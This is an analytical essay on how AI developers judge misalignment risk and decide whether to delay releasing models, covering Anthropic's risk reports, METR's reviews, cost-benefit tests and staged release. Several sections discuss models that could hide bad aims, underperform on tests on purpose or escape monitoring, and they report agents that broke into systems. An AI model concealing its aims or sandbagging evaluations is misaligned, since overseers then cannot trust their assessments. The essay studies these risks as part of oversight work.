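The blogger nostalgebraist raised a related objection to the system card for Claude Opus 4, an earlier model, in *nostalgebraist's shortform*. While reading the card, the blogger kept wondering whether a deceptive model would have produced the same results. Although nostalgebraist strongly doubted that Opus 4 was dangerous, very little of that confidence came from the card. Redwood Research similarly questioned how much Anthropic's alignment assessment of Mythos Preview could establish.

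Passing an assessment is good evidence that a model has no hidden aims only if a model with such aims would probably have failed. Suppose that, before the assessment, there is a 1% chance that a model has dangerous hidden aims, and that a model without them passes 95% of the time.

| Chance that a model with hidden aims passes | Chance of hidden aims after a pass |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.95% |
| 10% | 0.11% |

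In the first case the developer has learned almost nothing from the assessment, even though the model passed. The same question applies to the outside tests in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. They found no unprompted sabotage of safety research, but how reassuring that is depends on whether a model inclined to sabotage would have revealed it in the tests.

Anthropic's main answer is that current models aren't good enough at hiding things. In its April assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued that earlier models could not have concealed coherent bad aims across so much use, so the lack of warning signs was evidence that they had no such aims. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because that model was a bigger step up from its predecessor than earlier models had been from theirs. Anthropic had also tried to train misaligned models on purpose and found that small changes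 to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment, but it had done that work with much weaker models.

By August, Anthropic's argument led with the claim that models are unlikely to be good at concealment. As thezvi summarized the evidence, models do badly when they have to reason without writing their thoughts down, disguise their actions or misbehave only at chosen moments. This evidence, too, comes from tests, and a model good at concealment might do badly in them on purpose. thezvi still thought the claim was probably true for now, partly because of evidence from inside the models.

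#### Evidence that can fail together

Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument makes an undetected mistake less dangerous, because both arguments would have to fail. Anthropic uses several kinds of evidence that it describes as often independent, including behavioural tests, staff use, monitoring of training and experience with earlier models.

If four independent kinds of evidence each had a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model, all four would miss it once in 10,000 cases. But suppose there is also a 2% chance that the model is good enough at concealment to defeat all four. The chance of missing it rises to slightly over 2%, about 200 times as high. thezvi noted that Anthropic acknowledges many of its other claims would fail if it were wrong about concealment. Anthropic's August report also lists stronger concealment and more frequent suspicion of being tested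 among its limitations.

### Staff judgement, and METR's review

A test is saturated when models score so well that it can no longer measure improvement. It can still show that a model has reached a certain level, but not how far the model exceeds it. According to Axios, Anthropic was less confident in August than before in its judgement of the internal "Model 2", because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured gains in ability.

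The February risk report already had the same problem. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, so its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, reviewed this part of the report and found that its evidence did not adequately support the conclusion (METR, 2026).

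METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey in detail. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was a chance of under 50%, so people who thought the chance was 45% and people who thought it was 0.1% had to give the same answer. This difference is crucial to a claim of very low risk. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%.

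Five of the 16 employees first chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It also thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

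The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Staff read at the start that their answers would help rule a higher danger level in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". Based on its own experiments with software developers, METR also doubted that people accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

Apart from the survey, METR thought Anthropic needed to rule out more than the full automation of research. If people chose only the direction while AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, research could still speed up enough to cause the harm Anthropic was worried about.

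METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in important fields, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model doing so. The risk report's argument was inadequate but its conclusion was probably right, so a flaw in such a report doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

Much of this outside evidence is missing for a withheld model. METR stated that its review did not apply to Mythos Preview. In an earlier review, from March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but added that it would have been less confident without weeks of public use with no major incidents. Use by employees and a few dozen partners provides much less evidence of this kind, so a low rating is harder to confirm for a withheld model. This is a weak reason to release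 one, because the developer would have to take the risk to measure it.

#### How independent the reviews were

Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of METR's review of automated research, but it allowed publication without redactions. It had also let METR say publicly that the review was under way, which would have made a veto easier to notice. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive information.

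Anthropic had the same veto in October, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed its August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. After comments from the company, they changed some wording and improved part of their method, but did not change their conclusions. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. METR's agreement is useful evidence about the reasoning but weaker evidence about the facts, because METR was working from Anthropic's account of them.

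### Mistakes that came to light late

Anthropic has found several mistakes only after publishing a rating that might have accounted for them. One of the four break-ins, in January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report. The company did not find it until August. Its first search for such incidents missed it because it left out a set of transcripts that Anthropic discovered only while collecting material for METR.

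thezvi used these incidents to question Anthropic's claim that it would notice if its models misbehaved badly. As he saw it, the company had overlooked around 141,000 runs with unintended internet access until events at OpenAI led to a review. Anthropic's later search was much more thorough. Automated checks reduced the 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

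Safeguards against weapons also had a gap. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's cybersecurity aspects, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed classifier problem that had lasted eleven months. The company then retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, because classifiers had been one of the main supports for its earlier rating.

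Anthropic also made smaller corrections. Three days after publishing its April assessment, it clarified that its staff had tried to defeat only one key component of the system for monitoring training. It had never measured how well it screened out training tasks that rewarded cheating, and it knew that some had got through. In October, Anthropic told investors that its monitoring did not cover every use of its models and might miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

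These discoveries should make a reader less confident in the rest of the argument. But they are a poor way to compare developers, because a company that searches 481 million transcripts will find more mistakes than one that doesn't search. thezvi's opinion of Anthropic improved after the August report, because he had expected errors at least as bad and had not expected the company to disclose them all.

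### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic had published a similar rating before the current policy existed. In October 2025, as practice for future requirements, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models the company had deployed by that summer.

| Date | Subject | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models deployed by summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
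| February 2026 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "Low" in the summary, "very low" in the detailed section |
| 25 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, corrected card | Very low |
| 14 August 2026 | Mainly Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

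The June entries differ because of a drafting error. In the executive summary of the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the risk "remains" low, although the previous rating had been very low. On 25 June it corrected the summary to match the detailed section, which rated the risk very low. A month later, in the card for Claude Opus 5, it again described its rating of Fable 5 as very low. Anyone who compares an early copy of the June card with the August report will see a rating of low in both and miss that Anthropic raised its rating.

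The error had gone uncorrected for 16 days. On a numerical scale, someone might have noticed sooner that a figure was ten times too high, but "low" and "very low" are easy to confuse.

In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the August change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. In terms of the formula, Anthropic mostly raised its estimate of the chance that its argument was unsound, and left the estimate based on the argument largely unchanged. thezvi strongly agreed with the change, writing that even if he had accepted all of Anthropic's claims, he would have wanted a rating of "low" because the whole analysis might be wrong.

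The January break-in and the weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring predated August, but the company had only just learned about some of them. The risk in February may therefore have been higher than the "very low" rating suggested, and part of the rise from February to August may be a correction of that rating.

Anthropic does not appear to have changed the rating again by early December. Under its policy, the next full risk report is due by about mid-February 2027.

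### When uncertainty means the risk is overstated

Mistakes in an assessment can also make a risk look too large. Ord and colleagues considered the objection that greater uncertainty might just as well lower the probability of a catastrophe. They accepted this in general, but not when the estimate is already extremely low, because it can hardly go any lower.

Suppose an argument puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is unsound. At best, the risk is zero if the argument is unsound, and the total risk falls only to 0.99 in a million. At worst, catastrophe is certain if the argument is unsound, and the total rises to about one in 100.

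Larger estimates leave more room for error in both directions. Suppose a developer estimates a 10% chance of a major cyberattack if it sells a model to everyone, but there is a 20% chance that its argument is wrong and the true figure is 1%. Allowing for that mistake lowers the estimate to 8% + 0.2% = 8.2%.

Cautious assumptions can have a much bigger effect, because they multiply. If an attack requires five steps and the developer, to be safe, doubles the estimated chance of success at each one, its final estimate will be 32 times too high. A reader who then adds another allowance for uncertainty will overstate the risk even more.

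For Mythos Preview, doubts about the assessment are therefore a reason to treat the four catastrophic risks as somewhat higher than Anthropic's arguments implied, at least if its ratings stand for very small probabilities. The same doubts may not be a reason to raise the estimated danger of cyberattacks, which was never supposed to be tiny. Anthropic could have overestimated that danger, for example because nobody was defending the simulated networks in AISI's tests.

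Overestimating a risk matters most when the correct figure would change the decision. In the earlier example, where a six-month delay results in 50,000 deaths and the disaster would kill ten million people, waiting is worthwhile only if it removes more than a 0.5% chance of disaster. A developer that estimates the chance at 1% should wait. If that estimate is four times too high because of cautious assumptions, the real chance is 0.25%, and the delay will result in twice as many deaths as it can be expected to prevent.

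## When delay is worth its cost

A developer that withholds a model for two months loses sales, and its customers lose the use of the model. The developer can use that time to study the model, improve its safeguards and help others repair vulnerable software. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents and on whether another company releases an equally capable model in the meantime.

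### The value of keeping a choice open

Two economics papers from 1974 showed that waiting can have a value of its own when people can undo one choice but not the other. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher wrote about the development of natural areas in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. If people leave a valley alone this year, they can still dam it next year, when they may know more about what the valley is worth, but they can't undo the flooding once they build the dam. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open option value.

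Suppose an AI model has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of being dangerous. A safe model produces $10 billion of benefit in each of two periods. A dangerous one does $100 billion of net harm, no matter when the developer releases it. If the developer waits one period, it will find out which kind it has.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = $8 billion |
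| Never release | $0 |
| Wait one period, then release regardless | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −$1 billion |
| Wait one period, then release only if the model is safe | 0.9 × 10 = $9 billion |

Waiting is better than releasing now, because the developer can cancel the release if it learns bad news in the meantime. If it learned nothing, waiting would turn an expected gain of $8 billion into an expected loss of $1 billion. Releasing now is still better than never releasing, so a developer that considers only those two choices will release the model.

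Waiting is also worth less if the developer can undo a release. If it could withdraw a dangerous model before the model did any damage, releasing at once would be worth 0.9 × $20 billion = $18 billion, twice as much as waiting.

Real releases fall between these extremes, since a developer can cut off access but can't recall published weights, saved exploits or harm already done. Waiting is therefore most valuable before a developer publishes weights. If the developer keeps the weights private, the value of waiting depends on whether it would notice misuse before a user did something irreversible. Mythos Preview wrote one of its more complicated Linux exploits in less than a day, so closing an attacker's account a week later would have achieved little.

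Option value doesn't justify every delay, because a lost month of benefit can't be recovered either. Some faults appear only when many people use a model, so a developer may also learn more by releasing it to a limited group than by withholding it from everyone outside the company.

### A test for a delay

The costs and benefits of a delay fit into one comparison. Delay pays if

*p* × *d* × *H* > *m* × *b*

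where

- *p* is the chance that early release causes a serious harm
- *H* is the size of that harm
- *d* is the share of the harm that waiting averts
- *m* is the length of the delay in months
- *b* is the benefit lost in each month.

Early release causes expected harm of *p* × *H*. The delay removes a share *d* of this, so it prevents *p* × *d* × *H* and costs *m* × *b*. Rearranged, the test gives the lowest probability at which the delay is worthwhile:

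*p* > (*m* × *b*) ÷ (*d* × *H*)

Suppose the model is worth $1 billion a month and a two-month delay would avert half of a $500 billion harm. The delay is worth its cost if the probability of the harm is above 2 ÷ (0.5 × 500) = 0.8%. If the harm is only $1 billion, the threshold rises to 2 ÷ (0.5 × 1) = 400%. Even if that harm were certain, the delay would cost $2 billion and avert only $500 million of harm.

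| Size of the harm | A harm of roughly this size | Delay pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Anthropic's compliance threshold for catastrophic financial damage | Never |
| $5 billion | A 1% rise in cybercrime for a year, based on Anthropic's rough estimate of its cost | 80% |
| $50 billion | A 10% rise for a year | 8% |
| $500 billion | All cybercrime in a year | 0.8% |

So financial damage can be large enough to count as catastrophic for legal compliance and still be too small to justify a two-month delay. *H* should also include deaths and injuries, which means assigning them a monetary value.

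#### Which numbers are guesses

The developer chooses *m*, though it can't know the length in advance if the delay ends when some condition is met. Revenue gives some evidence about *b*. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month from all its products, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's stock-market prospectus. A new model adds only what it offers beyond the models customers can already buy. If it added a fifth to revenue, that would be about $1.1 billion a month. Revenue is a rough measure of benefit, because customers often gain more than they pay, while part of what they pay only covers the cost of running the model.

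The other three numbers are mostly guesses. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a possible size for *H*. He worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But he was describing agents more capable than those that existed in September, so his figure is weak evidence of how much harm Mythos Preview could have done in April.

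No developer has published *p* for a withheld model, so the risk Anthropic calls "low" could be above or below the 0.8% threshold. *d* may be the hardest to estimate, since nobody can count the attacks that a delay prevented.

For Mythos Preview, about two months passed between the announcement in April and the sale of Claude Fable 5 in June. If general sale would have led to $5 billion of extra cybercrime, and the other assumptions hold, the delay was worthwhile only if the chance of that harm exceeded 80%. That threshold assumes *b* was $1 billion a month, but it was probably much lower because the partners already had access for cyber defence, one of the model's most valuable uses. At $100 million a month, the threshold falls to 8%, which seems much easier to meet for a model that writes working exploits overnight.

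The developer's own calculation may also be quite different, because it loses sales by delaying, while the victims of an attack would bear most of the damage. A company that counted only its own profits would use a much smaller *H* and release too early.

#### How long to wait

A delay can pass the test as a whole and still last too long. The developer should wait another month only if the extra harm averted in that month is worth more than *b*.

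Suppose the expected harm, *p* × *H*, is $10 billion and each month of delay costs $1 billion. Repairs and better safeguards avert 30% of the harm in the first month ($3 billion), another 15% in the second ($1.5 billion) and another 7% in the third ($0.7 billion). The developer should release the model after two months, because the third month costs more than the harm it prevents, even though a three-month delay would prevent $5.2 billion of harm at a total cost of $3 billion.

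### When a rival releases an equal model

The calculation so far assumes that attackers can't get the same abilities elsewhere. If a rival releases an equally capable model after one month, attackers can use it before a three-month repair is finished. The share *d* should therefore include only the harm that people can prevent before a rival's release.

Suppose repairs made during a four-month delay would avert half of a $500 billion harm, one eighth each month, and each month of delay costs $1 billion. Without rivals, the delay is worth its cost if the probability of the harm, *p*, is above 1.6%. If a rival releases an equivalent model after one month, the same four-month delay averts only an eighth of the harm, and *p* must be above 6.4%. A developer that ends its delay when the rival releases its model loses $1 billion instead of $4 billion, so the threshold returns to 1.6%. A delay can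 therefore be worth its cost even if a rival is about to release an equivalent model, but continuing it after that release may not be.

A short head start is less useful if most patches arrive late. If a rival releases an equally capable model 30 days into the 135 that Anthropic allows maintainers, many patches may not exist yet.

Two models with equal abilities may also differ in how dangerous they are. A rival model that blocks most requests for attacks gives ordinary criminals little extra help. A model with downloadable weights is more dangerous, because its users can remove the refusals.

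#### How long the head start has lasted

Mythos Preview's measured head start depends on the ability tested and the version of the model. On AISI's simulated company network, GPT-5.5 had matched the early version by May 2026, so the head start on that test lasted about a month. The stronger version that partners used was still ahead of GPT-5.5, including at writing exploits.

Models with downloadable weights took longer to catch up. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model of this kind, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. That was six months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, at the short end of the 6 to 12 months that Cheng and colleagues predicted in May. By then, the 135-day limit had passed for the flaws Anthropic reported to maintainers in early April. That doesn't prove that maintainers had fixed the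 flaws or that users had installed the patches, but the delay had lasted long enough to be useful.

Competition was also close in the autumn. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a blog post hostile to Amodei's proposals. Google claimed that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. The index doesn't measure the ability to attack computers, though in Mythos Preview that ability improved along with coding.

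Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are usually no more than a few months apart and that they lead Chinese models by no more than 6 to 12 months, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. By this estimate, a leading US company can often delay a release by two months without a US rival catching up, but rarely by a year.

Anthropic finished training the first Claude in 2022, but Amodei decided not to release it because he wanted more safety testing and feared starting a race to build more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and a race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that holding Claude back probably cost the company billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected the decision was right but that this was "not totally clear-cut". The delay seems to have done almost nothing to prevent a race, though it gave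 Anthropic time for tests.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five developers each have a model that would do more harm than good if anyone released it. Each studies the question carefully but has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release would be beneficial. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases its model is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. That member is most likely to have overestimated the benefits, so a group of careful, well-meaning developers can be much more likely to release a harmful model than any one of them would be alone.

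Each developer can reduce this risk by demanding stronger evidence than it would if it were alone. A developer that thinks release is slightly beneficial should ask why others with similar models have held back, and give some weight to their judgement. If all five developers reduced their chance of a mistake from 10% to 2%, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 41% to about 10%.

One careless developer can undo most of this progress. If four developers each have a 2% chance of making a mistake and a fifth has a 50% chance, the chance that at least one of them makes a mistake is still about 54%. It would have been 67% if the other four had stayed at 10%, so their restraint helps, but it doesn't reduce the risk from the fifth.

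The true numbers could be better or worse. Developers that rely on the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the chance that at least one of them is wrong. But developers earn money from releasing a model, which gives them all a reason to err toward release.

The unilateralist's curse matters most for the first release of a dangerous ability, because a second model with the same ability usually adds less harm. In April 2026, Anthropic appears to have been the only developer with a model so good at writing exploits, so withholding it could reduce harm even though Anthropic had no power over its rivals. When several companies have equally capable models, one company achieves much less by withholding its own.

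A delay by one company may still have indirect effects. *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on LessWrong, rejects the argument that a lone pause would only let a less careful company take the lead, because that argument leaves out a pause's many other possible effects. A pause might, for instance, persuade legislators that the danger is real or make it easier for employees at other companies to demand one there. Anthropic's delay in 2022 shows that rivals don't always follow, but few people outside the company knew about it at the time, so it could hardly have persuaded anybody.

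### Amodei's case for a slower pace

Amodei calls his answer to the problem of rivals a race to the top, in which a leading company shows that careful practices are possible and competition for staff and customers then pushes others to adopt them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in those practices.

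In the 12 September essay, he argued that the whole industry had to slow down. AI was helping to build its successors faster than before, and OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. That year's models were too weak to show the misbehaviour that researchers needed to study, so *d* in the test was close to zero. He now thinks today's models offer plenty to study, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

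Amodei's plan had three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI the day the essay came out, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

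Altman's promise is some evidence that the race to the top works, at least for practices that cost little. But admitting evaluators, unlike withholding a model, doesn't require a company to give up sales. Mowshowitz also noted that companies follow Anthropic towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices.

In the November essay, published on the 30th, Amodei went further. He wanted a federal law with mandatory risk assessments, outside tests, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and the power to block a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. He still called a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely.

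Such a law would deal with the unilateralist's curse directly, because the most optimistic developer could no longer decide alone. But a regulator's mistakes would have much wider effects. Freedom Bunker reported that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made this objection the day the essay was published. He called the regulator the plan's single point of failure and complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. He also expected the rules to favour companies that can afford large legal teams.

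### The release pause and the training delay

Amodei announced two delays in the November essay. In one, according to a passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Amodei explained that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard he thought more capable models required. The passage says the pause pushed back "some model launches" but doesn't name the models or give a date for their release.

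In the other case, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model. The delay gives the company time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment.

| | Pause in general releases | Delay of training |
|---|---|---|
| What it applies to | New frontier models, not named | The next frontier model, before pretraining |
| Main purpose | Better classifiers against misuse | Better protection of weights and better alignment |
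| When it ends | When the classifiers are good enough; no date announced | In January at the earliest, after at least six weeks |
| Does it withhold a finished model? | Yes | No |

Some news reports confused the training delay with the release pause. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes the training delay as a pause in release, and Johnson's article applies the six weeks to the public release of a model. A CNN report carried by Scripps News and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* both distinguish the two. Only the release pause is withholding in the ordinary sense. The training delay takes nothing away from customers now, though it will probably postpone a future release.

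The release pause doesn't apply to models already on sale. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on a personal blog. Either the pause began after those releases or it doesn't cover such updates.

Anthropic has described how it is using the time. Nolan reported that it had moved dozens of technical staff from its model-building teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. According to Business Today, it had also set up restricted computing systems for its most sensitive weights and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These changes make it more plausible that the delays will prevent some harm, although a count of fixed issues doesn't show how serious they were. Most of the changes concern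 theft and alignment, so they don't show how soon the misuse classifiers will be ready.

#### What the delays cost

Amodei called the delays to release and to internal use costly, but the news reports give no dollar estimate. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he described six weeks as "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, six weeks would be about half of it.

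In October, he had made a similar claim about Mythos. As Constantin reported, he wrote that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, and that it had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), reported that he said these four months helped many companies get ahead of AI models with strong attack abilities. But four months overstates the delay, because Anthropic spent about the first six weeks testing the model and using it internally, and would have needed some of that time even for an ordinary release.

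Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the November essay, the Associated Press reported. The rise may not show that investors thought the delays would cost the company little, because other things could have affected the price. Tech Trenches pointed out that MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it. Nolan mentioned rumours that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption. Part of the announcement also wasn't news to investors, because the company's prospectus, filed on 26 October, had disclosed a delay of more than a month in training a new model.

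#### The critics

Tech Trenches mainly complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check the training delay. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when training starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The blogger still believes the company postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The same complaint applies to the release pause, which has no end date at all. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who include staff from METR, could make both delays easier to verify if the company let them publish their findings.

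Other critics think Anthropic is doing far too little. On the day of its stock-market debut, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, except by admitting evaluators. In the prospectus, Anthropic also warned that other companies might not adopt similar safety measures, leaving risks it could not fully reduce, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The two delays show that Anthropic will accept some disadvantage without waiting for its rivals, though a six-week delay is much shorter than the year or two Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk.

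In his response to the November essay, Zvi Mowshowitz asked Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. The answer would show which of Amodei's objections to a pause matters most. If he is mainly worried that authoritarian states would overtake the United States, an agreement that included them would remove that worry. If he thinks the benefits of AI are too great to postpone, or that companies can already build it safely, he would reject a long pause even if nobody could take advantage of it.

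## Staged and restricted release

Delaying a model's release sacrifices fewer of its benefits if some people can use it while everyone else waits. For two months in 2026, the public could not buy a model like Mythos Preview, but about 50 organisations were using Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public but limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Both developers hoped to keep most of a model's benefits while restricting its most dangerous uses.

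### Four ways to restrict a model

A developer can limit who uses a model, what they may use it for, what the model will do for them, or when they can get each version.

| Restriction | How the developer enforces it | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| By user | Invitations and identity checks | Mythos Preview's partners | Somebody shares or steals an account |
| By permitted use | Contracts and monitoring | Mythos Preview, for cybersecurity only | A partner ignores the terms |
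| By blocked capability | Trained refusals and classifiers | Claude Fable 5 | Users find a way around the block |
| By time or model size | Smaller versions first, larger ones later | GPT-2 | Somebody else builds the larger version |

A partner whose contract allows only defensive work can still ask the model for an attack program, and may get one before anybody notices, so developers usually use contractual limits only with customers they have identified and can hold responsible. A classifier is meant to block dangerous answers no matter who asks, so it can also protect a model that millions of strangers use, though it blocks some honest requests too.

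Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, described the theory behind most of these arrangements in *Structured Access* (2022). Structured access lets people use a model remotely, normally over the internet, without receiving the model itself. Shevlane argued that the developer has to control how people use the model and also prevent them from modifying or copying it. Controls on use achieve little without controls on copying, because anyone who has the weights can ignore them.

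Releasing small versions first is the only one of the four methods that still works when the developer publishes the weights, though the developer can't withdraw a version once its weights are out.

### What a stage can achieve

During a period of limited access, the developer can learn how people use the model and where it fails. Before widening access, the developer should have looked for specific failures across enough uses to have a good chance of seeing them, among users who resemble the next group to get access. Six months without incidents among vetted partners would provide a lot of evidence about accidents but very little about how criminals would use the model.

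Limited access can also give defenders a head start on repairing software flaws. The right evidence for ending this stage is the share of important flaws that defenders have repaired, with the fixes installed on the machines that run the software. The number of flaws found can be misleading. If partners find 1,000 serious flaws and repair 100, an attacker who gets the same model could still exploit the other 900.

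Finally, a staged release gives the developer time to build safeguards. To show that the safeguards are ready, the developer should first decide which kinds of successful attack would postpone the release, then have skilled, well-paid testers attack the exact version it plans to release.

These aims can be met at different times. If classifiers reliably stop a model from writing exploits, the developer can sell it before maintainers have repaired everything. If a rival is about to publish the weights of an equally capable model, repairs matter much more than the developer's classifiers. A developer should say which aim each stage serves, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the stage ended too early.

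### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI made staged release famous with GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI described the full model but published only the smallest of four versions. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse.

| Date in 2019 | Version published | Size in parameters (learned numbers) |
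|---|---|---|
| 14 February | Small | 124 million |
| May | Medium | 355 million |
| 20 August | Large | 774 million |
| 5 November | Full | 1.5 billion |

Between release stages, OpenAI watched for misuse and gave selected researchers the larger versions, so it limited who could use the model as well as which sizes were public.

Irene Solaiman, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and colleagues reported on the experiment in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Other partners showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which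 the company thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but this kind of misuse is hard to detect because machine-written articles aren't labelled as such.

OpenAI couldn't control how long the delay would be useful. In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-size model, more than two months before OpenAI released its own.

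OpenAI didn't know in February 2019 what it knew in November, and the public lost very little by waiting nine months for the full version of GPT-2. The delay looks unnecessary in hindsight because GPT-2 is very weak by today's standards, and in August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of a model with 117 billion parameters, almost 80 times as many. Some researchers accused the company from the start of seeking publicity, and the episode has since made it easier to dismiss warnings about stronger models. A better criticism is that OpenAI listed factors it would consider, such as signs of misuse and the chance of replication, without naming any result that would have stopped the next step.

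For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI sold access over the internet and kept the weights, which is structured access in Shevlane's sense.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview. Without credits, partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, a job with a million input tokens of code and 200,000 output tokens costs $50, so the credits would cover up to two million such jobs.

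Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, 4% of the value of the credits. In hindsight this balance looks wrong, because people turned out to be much scarcer than model runs.

#### Unauthorised access

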